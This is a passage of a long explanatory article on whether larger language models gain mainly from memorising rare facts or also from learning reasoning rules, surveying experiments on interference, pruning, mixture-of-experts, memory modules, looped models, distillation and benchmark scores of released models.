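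Both results can be true because overall loss and most sets of test questions mainly reflect what is common in the text. A task that takes up a few tokens in every 4 million has almost no effect on the average loss, so two models can match on overall loss while only one has learned the task.

At this frequency, the larger models also reached a lower loss on the comparison task than smaller models trained with the same amount of compute on more text.

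### Looking for interference inside the models

A model could get the planted comparisons right in several ways, so the researchers looked inside one that had learned the task for the hidden order of the 100 tokens. They found that a single direction in an early layer's output represented this order. When they took a token's position along that direction from one example and inserted it into another, the model's answer changed to match the inserted position in 96 per cent of cases, so the model was using the order to make its predictions. For modular addition, they found wave-like patterns that repeat as the numbers increase, which suit sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Both kinds of structure appeared sooner in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

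The team then used gradients to measure interference. They planted 100 comparisons in every hundredth batch and focused on the neurons most involved in the task. At each step, they calculated the gradient for all 10,000 comparisons together, which gives the direction that would improve the task fastest. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely other gradients lined up with it. A value of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed.

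In the 1B model, gradients from batches with planted comparisons had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 to the task direction. The part of the gradient that came from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.00008 ± 0.02, so on average it didn't push the model towards or away from the task. In the 300M model, gradients from batches with planted comparisons had a similarity of 0.04 ± 0.04.

The 20M model's similarity, by contrast, varied widely from batch to batch, even when a batch contained comparisons. Ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09, so most of the apparent progress on the task came from accidental overlap. Huang and colleagues interpret this as interference.

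The average of 0.10 is positive, and a push in the task's direction should help, so the average is not direct evidence that ordinary text damaged what the small model had learned. The wide swings are more relevant because they can drown out the small, infrequent signal from the planted examples. The best evidence of forgetting is still that performance slipped between batches with planted comparisons.

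Geometry may explain some of the difference between the models. Two random directions overlap less when there are more dimensions, and the 1B model is about 11 times as wide as the 20M one, so its accidental overlaps should be roughly a third as large. The measured spread was between a quarter and a fifth as large (0.02 against 0.09). Liu, Liu and Gore use the same effect of width to explain the scaling law, although they apply it to how a model represents features rather than to how it updates them.

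### From remembered examples to a rule

In Wei's two guesses, memorising facts and learning complex heuristics are separate advantages of size. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorising leads to learning heuristics. A model that rarely sees a task cannot work out the rule from a single batch, so it has to keep some trace of each example until it has seen enough of them to find the pattern.

In the comparison task, one planted example might show that "address" has a smaller number than "analyze", and a later one that "analyze" has a smaller number than "resort". A model that still retains some of the first example can order all three words, and so compare "address" with "resort" without having seen that pair. A model that has lost the first example learns only about the second pair. A small model may therefore fail to learn a rule because it loses the earlier examples, even if it has ample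 capacity to store the rule.

The runs on modular addition look like grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In an early demonstration with modular division, a small network fitted its training examples almost perfectly, but took about 1,000 times as many steps to begin improving on unseen ones. Among the OLMo models, only the larger ones whose training text often included additions moved from memorising them to getting new ones right.

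Memorising doesn't always lead to a rule, though. Google PAIR, a research group that publishes interactive explanations of machine learning, shows that grokking depends on model size, the amount of data and weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. With too little weight decay, one of its networks only memorised. With more, it memorised first and generalised later. With more still, it improved on training and test examples together, without a separate memorising stage. So memorising first may be unnecessary for a task with plenty of examples.

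Huang and colleagues limit their claim to rare tasks, and their evidence for it is mostly indirect. Larger models retained more from each batch of comparisons and did better on unseen pairs, but size could have caused both separately. The experiments with longer gaps between batches are more persuasive, because they made retention harder without changing the model or the number of examples. A direct test would make a large model forget the planted examples between batches and check whether it still found the rule.

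Differences in training data may explain why the result also seems to conflict with Barron and White's toy networks, where the smaller ones found rules and the larger ones memorised. Those networks trained on little besides the toy tasks, so the small ones didn't have to retain rare examples across long stretches of other text. In the OLMo runs, most of the training text was unrelated to the task, which is much closer to how uncommon rules appear in a small language model's training data.

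### How far the explanation reaches

The planted tasks are artificial. Each example is three tokens long, always starts a passage and has a fixed form, whereas a natural rule can appear anywhere and in many wordings. The researchers chose frequencies in the range of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, and note that results might differ for tasks that are much rarer or much more common.

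The researchers varied how often a task appeared in the language models' training text but not how complex it was, because they had no good way to measure the complexity of a natural task. Their evidence that complexity delays learning comes only from the simple network. So the OLMo runs support the idea that small models miss rare rules, but they don't show that small models miss common rules because of their complexity. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on that point.

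The four larger models all had 16 layers and differed mainly in width, so the runs also provide little evidence about Wei's suggestion that depth helps with complex functions. Every model used the same initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The best learning rate usually varies with model size, and larger updates speed up both learning and forgetting, so tuning the rate separately for each model might have narrowed or widened the gap.

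Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or what they call over-trained models. The small models did train far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain their failures. But the 1B model had only about 160 tokens per parameter, while Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly 1,900. The runs therefore don't show whether a model of 1 billion parameters or more would learn the rarest tasks with that much training.

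The team presents interference as one of several explanations that can all be true. Some rules may not fit in a small model, and larger models also learn more from each example. Luck at the start of training may also matter. A network begins with random parameters, and a wider one has more random features, so some of them are more likely to partly match a rule already. The wider network could then learn the rule from fewer examples, even if it forgot as much as a smaller one. That would also help explain why Baherwani and colleagues found that some small models learned to continue a repeated sequence while others of the same size never did.

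Where interference is the main obstacle, Huang and colleagues suggest making the target task more frequent in the training text, much as Gu and colleagues did with biographies. This is cheaper than building a larger model, but it works only for tasks the developer has thought to include. A larger model can learn rare tasks that nobody has singled out.

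## Experiments that separate recall from reasoning

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has to remember rare examples before it can learn a rule. Even if they are right, a trained model might use far more parameters for facts than for reasoning. Researchers have tested this by removing parameters from trained models, trading model size against training data, and building networks in which storage and computation can grow separately.

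### Removing parameters

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 billion to 33 billion parameters. Pruning means setting some of a trained model's parameters to zero. Their main method pruned one layer at a time, removing the parameters whose loss would change the layer's output least and adjusting the others to compensate. They did not train the models further.

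Some of their tests asked trivia questions with no supporting text, so a model had to answer from memory. Others included a passage containing the answer, although a model could ignore it and answer from memory. To rule that out, the team also used passages that gave a false answer, and counted the false answer as correct. In the last group of tests, which involved no facts, the prompt listed 32 examples, each with four numbers and a label that followed a hidden rule, and the model had to label a new set of numbers.

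The table shows how much the team could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value (from 60 per cent to below 57, for example).

| Test | Source of the answer | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Memory | 30 per cent |
| WebQuestions, question only | Memory | 40 per cent |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Passage or memory | 50 per cent |
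| Natural Questions with a passage | Passage or memory | 60 per cent |
| Natural Questions with a false passage | Passage | 70 per cent |
| Labelling sets of numbers | Examples in the prompt | 60 to 70 per cent |

As models were pruned, recall therefore failed well before the ability to use information in the prompt. Pruned models also maintained their performance on versions of the number tests that were hard even for the full models, so the result was not just due to the tests being too easy to reveal damage.

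A pruned model learned its skills while it still had all its parameters. The experiment therefore shows how many parameters are needed to keep a skill, which may be fewer than are needed to learn it. To check, Jin and colleagues compared OPT models that Meta had trained separately at different sizes on the same amount of text. Recall fell by more than 5 per cent when going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion, but when the prompt contained the answer, a model with 6.7 billion stayed within 5 per cent of the largest one. This supports the same ranking, although the comparison can't show where recall begins to fail because it included no model between 13 billion and 30 billion. Using an answer in the prompt also requires a minimum number of parameters, since the smaller nanochat models usually failed to do it.

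The team also pruned different parts of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Removing 60 per cent of the feed-forward layers hurt recall much more than removing 60 per cent of the attention layers, while the two cuts did similar damage on the number tests. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that, after long training, networks without feed-forward layers could store about as many facts as networks with them. Both results can be right, since a model may keep most of its facts in feed-forward layers when it has them and use other layers when it doesn't.

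### The best size for a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations could train a model with 400 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. If facts depend more on size than reasoning does, the best model for factual questions should be larger than the best model for reasoning questions.

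In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues tested whether the best model size for a given compute budget differs between knowledge and reasoning, using code as a stand-in for reasoning. They used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the loss on correct answers to knowledge questions and programming tasks, then fitted a curve of loss against model size for each budget and found its lowest point. The best size for knowledge was generally larger than an ordinary scaling law recommends, and the best size for code was smaller. They first saw this pattern on one group of test sets and then confirmed it on a second.

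The training text was about 58 per cent knowledge-rich documents and 20 per cent code, so the mixture might have caused the difference. To test this, the team varied the share of knowledge from 22 to 85 per cent and the share of code from 11 to more than 80 per cent at the smallest compute budget. Raising either share increased the best model size for that skill, probably because a model that sees more relevant text gains more from extra capacity. But knowledge still needed a larger model than code when their shares were equal. The team suggests that code is easier to compress, since one rule can cover many programs while unrelated facts have to be stored one by one.

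Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning because it also requires recall. The best model size was larger for tests that covered many programming languages than for tests that used only Python. This fits the compression explanation, since the syntax of a rarely used language is a kind of tail knowledge, but the team did not design the experiment to test that explanation.

### How the validation set moves the optimum

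Developers usually choose a model size by measuring loss on a validation set, a sample of text kept out of training. That loss averages over every skill the text requires, so the best size depends on the mixture of skills in the sample.

Suppose that the best size is *Nₖ* for knowledge and *N꜀* for code, and that the loss on each rises equally fast as the logarithm of the size moves away from its optimum. If knowledge has weight *w* in the validation set, the average loss is lowest at

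log *N* = *w* log *Nₖ* + (1 − *w*) log *N꜀*

If the best model size is 400 million parameters for knowledge and 200 million for code, a validation set that is three-quarters knowledge and one-quarter code gives an optimum of 336 million. Reversing those proportions lowers the optimum to 238 million, even though the models and their training data are the same.

Roberts and colleagues saw this effect with real validation sets. Losses on two samples of web pages followed the knowledge tests as the training mixture changed, while losses on a sample of code followed the programming tests. At the smallest compute budget, the choice of validation set changed the best model size by more than 30 per cent with the standard mixture and by nearly 50 per cent with some other mixtures. The difference still exceeded 10 per cent at the three largest budgets. The Chinchilla recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter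 is therefore a compromise between skills, and a different sample of text would give a somewhat different ratio.

### Adding parameters that rarely run

In a dense (ordinary) network, every parameter helps to process every token, so adding parameters adds computation. In a mixture of experts, a small router sends each token to only a few of the sub-networks, called experts. Adding experts therefore increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the number used for each token, called the active parameters.

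Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, used this design to compare memorisation with reasoning. To test memorisation, they trained models on invented phone books of up to 3 million entries and recorded the largest book each model could recall with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Capacity rose with total parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts ran for each token. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

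To test reasoning, the team had the models find the shortest route between two points in a network of 50 points. They trained each model on a million of these networks and tested it on new ones. Adding experts helped little. Accuracy rose with the number of active parameters, which depended on the model's width.

The team's mathematics shows why width can matter more than the number of experts. In one example, a one-layer model must decide whether two points are connected by a route of exactly two steps. The attention part of the layer must compress all the relevant information about the connections into a list of numbers, whose length depends on the model's width. The experts receive only that list, so if it is too short to hold the necessary information, no number of experts can recover what is missing. At equal total parameters, a model with *K* experts is only about 1/√*K* as wide as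 a dense one, so a model with 64 experts has about one-eighth of the width.

Memorisation has no such bottleneck, because the router can divide the examples among the experts. A dense model needs roughly *n* active parameters to memorise *n* arbitrary examples. A mixture of experts needs roughly √(*nm*), where *m* is its width, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million examples and a width of 100, that is on the order of 10,000 active parameters instead of a million.

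The same division appeared in language models trained on about 63 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions, but did worse on commonsense and mathematics tests. Among models with the same loss on held-out text, the mixture-of-experts models were better at factual questions and about equal at reasoning. Xia and colleagues found that dense models with equal loss had similar abilities whatever their size, but this evidently doesn't hold across different designs.

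### Can extra experts make reasoning worse?

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, each on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, scores on TriviaQA kept improving. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, could rise and then fall, even though the loss on ordinary text continued to improve. GSM8K scores were highest at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this amount of text.

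Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the scores but did not remove the decline. Taking the most common of 128 answers to each problem did not remove it either. Models that used more experts for each token did better at mathematics than others with the same loss, which again suggests that reasoning depends on how much computation each token receives.

The decline may come from a shortage of data rather than an excess of parameters. Since the amount of text was fixed, adding experts left fewer examples for each one to learn from. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more experts might help reasoning too if there were more training text.

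A later comparison found that extra experts help with more than facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The larger total raised the TriviaQA score from 33.0 to 48.8 per cent and the GSM8K score by even more, from 35.5 to 58.4.

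This doesn't refute Jelassi and colleagues' main result, because they compared mixtures of experts with dense models that had the same *total* number of parameters. A dense model with 27 billion parameters might have done even better at mathematics, but Cheng's team did not train one. Cheng's result shows that parameters which rarely run can help a lot on a test of reasoning. It also limits how far Nakamura's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies, since the mixture of experts had only about 10 tokens per parameter and still easily beat the dense model, which had about 64.

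### Moving rare facts outside the main network

Another way to separate storage from computation is to keep most facts in a large bank of parameters and load only the parameters relevant to each question. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, developed at Apple. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and kept splitting to get narrower topics. Each group had its own block of extra parameters, trained only on that group's documents. When a question arrives, the system finds the groups closest to the question's topic and adds their blocks to the main model.

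The smallest main model had 160 million parameters and loaded 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. As a control, the team trained a generic block of the same size, which the model could use for any question. The table gives average accuracy on tests that need specific knowledge, such as TriviaQA, and on tests that mostly need common knowledge, such as reading comprehension.

| Main model | Specific knowledge: generic block | Specific knowledge: fetched blocks | Common knowledge: generic block | Common knowledge: fetched blocks |
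|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.7% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| 410 million | 41.8% | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Fetching the right blocks added about 4 points on specific knowledge and less than 1 point on common knowledge. With its fetched blocks, the 160-million-parameter model scored 40.3 per cent on specific knowledge, almost matching the 40.9 per cent scored by an ordinary 410-million-parameter model.

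The gains were largest for rare facts. The ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for 17 per cent of the elements that appeared least often in the training text, and with memory it did so for 83 per cent. In the 410-million-parameter model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank lowered accuracy over all the elements from 70 to 20 per cent, which is good evidence that the fetched blocks contained the facts.

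This supports Wei's first guess in one respect, because a small network can answer many more questions about rare facts if it has somewhere else to store them. But the whole system is not small, since the bank has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the smallest main model. The design also reduces interference, because documents about football cannot overwrite a block that trains only on chemistry. The improvement may therefore come from extra storage, less forgetting, or both. Pouransari and colleagues emphasise forgetting, but they did not test the two explanations separately. They also left improvements in reasoning to future work.

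### When extra memory helps reasoning

The memory that Cheng and colleagues built, a large table that the model searches using the last two or three tokens, gave a less clear-cut result. After "Princess of Wales", for example, the model retrieves a stored list of numbers for that phrase and weights it according to the context. This lookup is close to the *n*-gram statistics that small models rely on, but it happens in a separate component.

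The team removed some experts from their 26.7-billion-parameter model and gave the freed 5.7 billion parameters to the table. The total number of parameters, the number active per token and the training data stayed the same.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts about less popular subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 0.2 |
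| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 3.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4% | 60.6% | 2.2 |

The table helped more with reasoning than with direct recall. The gain on GSM8K could be due to chance, since it is small and the test has only 1,319 problems, but the gain on BIG-Bench Hard is less likely to be.

The team's explanation is that an ordinary model spends its early layers working out what familiar phrases refer to. Earlier research found that a model needed about six layers to connect "Wales" to Diana, Princess of Wales. A table can supply much of this information at once, leaving more layers for the rest of the problem. As evidence, the team found that the internal representations at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

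When the researchers switched the table off in the trained model, it kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. The model had learned to work with the table, so removing it probably exaggerated the damage, but the factual tests still depended on it far more than reading comprehension did. The results are consistent with each other if stored patterns and reasoning use different parts of a model but compete for the same layers. In that case, more storage can improve reasoning indirectly, which makes it hard to attribute the benefits of size to one of Wei's guesses.

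### More computation with the same parameters

Looped models add computation without adding parameters, the opposite of mixture-of-experts models. They pass a token's representation through the same layers several times, so a network with two layers looped six times does as much computation as one with 12 layers but has about one-sixth of the parameters.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained networks that reuse the same layer to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a single layer used once got essentially nothing right. The same layer used 12 times scored 99.6 per cent, and an ordinary 12-layer network scored 100 per cent. On artificial school mathematics problems, one layer scored 24.5 per cent when used once and 73.2 per cent when used eight times, the same score as an ordinary eight-layer network.

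The team then trained language models on 250 billion tokens, using a 24-layer model with 1 billion parameters as the baseline. Looped models with fewer layers had higher loss and recalled facts less well, but on reasoning tests they came much closer to the baseline and sometimes beat it. Looping doesn't seem to add room for facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's measurement of storage and found about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar division in models with about 200 million parameters. Loops improved mathematics but did little for commonsense questions, where added memory showed promise.

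These results support Wei's remark that more layers could encode a more complex function. They also weaken the second guess as a claim about parameter count, because a rule that takes many steps may need few parameters.

A rule that needs few parameters can still be hard to learn from ordinary text. A 2026 paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series tested models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt listed three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. None reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The prompt contained all the facts in seven short sentences, so a lack of storage cannot explain the failure.

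Saunshi's networks learned their sums from training data that contained little else, while these models had to learn a two-step rule from general text. A much smaller network might be able to represent such a rule but fail to learn it from mixed data. Size could therefore still matter for reasoning by making rules easier to discover, as Baherwani and colleagues' experiments suggest.

### Why tests of reasoning also need facts

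Researchers do not agree on which tests measure reasoning. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. Jelassi and colleagues count it as a test of reasoning, Nakamura and colleagues as one of memorisation, and Pouransari and colleagues as one of specific knowledge. Cheng and colleagues use the ARC science questions to test reasoning, but Pouransari and colleagues class them as a test of specific knowledge. A larger model's higher score on either test could therefore be taken as evidence of better reasoning or of better recall.

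Most questions are hard to label as recall or reasoning because they require both. A science question may require a fact about friction and an inference from it. Even a mathematics problem about eggs may depend on knowing that a dozen is 12. A larger model that scores better on such questions may have learned more facts, become better at inference, or both. Artificial tests, such as Jin's lists of numbers and Jelassi's routes, avoid most of this problem, but they test only a small part of what people mean by reasoning.

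Reasoning can also affect the results of recall tests. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared models' answers to factual questions with and without writing out reasoning first. Reasoning let the models give correct answers that they otherwise failed to give even over many attempts, and less capable models benefited more. Some facts that a weaker model appears to lack may therefore be stored in its parameters but hard for it to retrieve. If the same is true of smaller models in general, tests that require an immediate answer overstate the difference in how much smaller and larger models have stored.

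## What larger and smaller released models turned out to be good at

Wei's two guesses imply different results for larger models. If extra parameters only help models memorise rare facts, each generation should recall more obscure facts but improve less and less at everything else. If they also help models learn heuristics, each generation should improve broadly, including in subjects such as mathematics, where memorised facts are of limited use.

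Comparing released models tests these forecasts only roughly, because developers change the data, the design and the later stages of training along with the size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also do not publish parameter counts for their main commercial models.

### Two forecasts, from 2021 and 2024

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) accepted that loss would keep falling with more compute and data, and that a model would need most human abilities to predict text perfectly. But nost questioned how quickly models would gain these abilities, since the most valuable ones might require the last small reductions in loss, far out of reach.

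On this view, most of the advance had already come with the smallest of the new models, such as BERT-Base and the smallest GPT-2. Larger versions would mainly "de-noise" existing abilities, making them more reliable and easier to bring out. Larger models would also write text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it".

Nost's main evidence was that GPT-3, given solved examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task. A prompt tests both whether a model can work out what the task is and whether it can do it. Larger models get better at both, so a rising score may partly reflect better guessing about what the tester wants. This is a third explanation for the benefits of size, separate from both of Wei's. The post is an unfinished draft, published with a note that Nost no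 longer fully supports some of its claims.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more hopeful about small models in a July 2024 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024). He argued that models are so large because training wastefully makes them memorise the internet, when the useful part is the demonstrations of thinking, which are "entangled" with knowledge in the text. He thought models would have to grow before they could shrink, because it takes a large model to rewrite the training text in a better form. He predicted that, with a perfect training set, even a model like GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, would be strong by the standards of 2024. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, might be slightly lower because it would not have memorised all of the chemistry.

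That agrees with Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, in which a small model trained on web text uses its capacity for whatever lowers the loss most. If Karpathy is right, small models should catch up with larger ones in reasoning but stay behind in recall.

### GPT-4.5

*Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, February 2025) described the model as the company's largest yet but did not give its size. OpenAI had scaled up the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason in writing before it answers. The table compares GPT-4.5 with the earlier GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a reasoning model whose name implies that it is small, although OpenAI has not published its size either.

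| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (MMLU in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

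GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. Its gain on obscure facts was large, but it also solved about 11 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with about 3 for GPT-4o, which is hard to explain by better recall. The gains from the larger training run therefore went beyond rare facts. Size may not account for all of the improvement, since OpenAI also used more data, changed the model's design and used new methods in the later stages of training.

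The results for o3-mini look much like Karpathy's forecast. It solved about 26 of the AIME problems and almost matched GPT-4o on academic knowledge, but it got far fewer obscure facts right. It rarely declined questions it could not answer, and gave wrong answers to 80 per cent of SimpleQA questions. Its skill at mathematics did not carry over to the freelance programming jobs, where it scored the lowest of the three models.

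### The same loss, different abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer later compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their general ability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes a model after the first stage of training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The capability index, which combines results from many tests, is Anthropic's internal version of one from the research group Epoch AI.

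| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so its improvement was general. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

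Reasoning also helped a little with facts. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 47 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, 9 points more than GPT-4o, which had the same loss. This fits the earlier finding that written reasoning can help a model recall stored facts that it fails to give when answering immediately. GPT-4.5, which did not reason first, scored 24 points more than GPT-4o.

In open models too, ability can improve without a lower loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with the same loss before the later stages of training, capability still rises about half as fast as it does for the best open models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts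 and no outside tools.

### Small and large models from the same family

Open-weight models make better comparisons because their developers publish the sizes. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. Both are mixtures of experts, and the number of parameters they use per token is much closer, at 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion. OpenAI's model card gives these scores without search or other tools. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

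| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, high effort | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| AIME 2025, low effort | 37.1% | 50.4% |
| AIME 2025, high effort | 91.7% | 92.5% |

The larger model led by 13 points in mathematics at low effort but by less than one at high effort, partly because both models were then close to a perfect score. The smaller model also seems to make up for its size by taking more steps, much as Saunshi and colleagues' networks did by running the same layers repeatedly. More steps help little with a fact the model never stored, and the larger model answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions. It still led by almost 9 points on GPQA, which requires both scientific knowledge and inference.

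The results for Google's Gemma 3 family, released in March 2025, are less clear-cut. These dense models do not generate long reasoning before each answer. The scores come from Google's technical report. MATH is a set of competition problems that are easier than those in AIME.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.2% | 48.0% |
| 4 billion | 4.0% | 75.6% |
| 12 billion | 6.3% | 83.8% |
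| 27 billion | 10.0% | 89.0% |

From 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grew by a factor of about 2.6 for both facts and mathematics. For facts it went from one right answer for every 24 wrong ones to one for every 9, and for mathematics from 3.1 right answers for every wrong one to 8.1. This ratio allows a fairer comparison than the scores themselves. The score for facts rose two and a half times and the score for mathematics by less than a fifth, but mathematics started at 75.6 per cent and had no room to rise two and a half times.

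Measured by the odds of a correct answer, the larger Gemma models improved as much at mathematics as at recall. From the smaller gpt-oss model to the larger one, the odds grew by a factor of 2.8 on facts but only 1.1 on AIME at high effort. So the small model's success at mathematics depends on being trained to reason at length and having the time to do it. Google also trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 14 trillion tokens and the 4-billion-parameter one on 4 trillion, so some of the larger model's advantage comes from data.

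### How small models learn to reason

Small models now get much of their skill at mathematics from text that larger models generated, or from practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

Training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" is called distillation. One version uses the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text gives the student a single right answer at each position, while the teacher gives a probability *qᵢ* to every token *i*. The student's penalty becomes

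−(*q*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *q*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

where *pᵢ* is the student's own probability for the same token. If a passage could continue with any of five words, the student learns about all five from one example instead of waiting for each to turn up. Google trained the Gemma 3 models this way.

In the other version, the student trains on the teacher's complete answers, including the working. A web page might give only 23 × 17 = 391, so a model has to get from the question to the answer in one step. A teacher might write that 23 × 10 = 230, that 23 × 7 = 161, and that the sum is 391. Each step needs only a simple rule applied to numbers already on the page. A chain of simple heuristics replaces one complex heuristic, and the training data contains many more examples of each simple one.

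The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It collected about 800,000 answers, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and used them to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives these results for AIME 2024:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
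| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% |

The smallest student model is the size of the largest GPT-2, and it solved three times as many of the competition mathematics problems as GPT-4o. Karpathy's forecast had come true for this kind of mathematics within six months. The two smallest students had a head start because they were built from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematical text.

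Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher's solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This only works if some attempts succeed. In 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a model that solves it one time in a thousand has only about a 6 per cent chance of doing so, and most of its practice teaches it nothing. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 47.0 per cent on AIME. A model of the same size that learned from R1's solutions scored 72.6 per cent.

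Neither kind of practice is a good way to supply rare facts. Learning whether an answer was right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, whereas one of Allen-Zhu and Li's random birth dates takes 16 bits to store. Solutions to algebra problems also seldom include facts about unrelated subjects, such as minor poets. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that the first stage of training gives a model knowledge and the later stages let it use that knowledge.

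The distilled models are hard to reconcile with Wei's second guess. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters can learn to solve competition problems, an ordinary model of that size fails at them because of its training data, not because it is too small to hold the rules. Nost was right to suspect that small models could do more than their answers to prompts suggested.

Size still mattered. Trained on the same solutions, the 32-billion-parameter student did two and a half times as well as the smallest one, and a much larger model had to find those solutions first. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models discover some rules more reliably, even when a smaller model has enough capacity for them. According to IT之家, Kaplan also accepts that models with stronger early training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Such unwritten reasoning is closer to what Wei meant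 by a complex heuristic than a long written solution is.

Nost's prediction that little would come of abstract reasoning was badly wrong, given the breakthroughs in mathematics that OpenAI reports. The models behind those breakthroughs combine better text prediction with reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so we can't tell from their results what size alone would have achieved.

### The quintillion-parameter forecast

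Kandpal and colleagues fitted a straight line to the BLOOM models' results, which implied that good recall of rare facts would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. Less than two years after they published that estimate, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5 per cent of SimpleQA questions from memory. In November 2025 Google reported 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from the same test.

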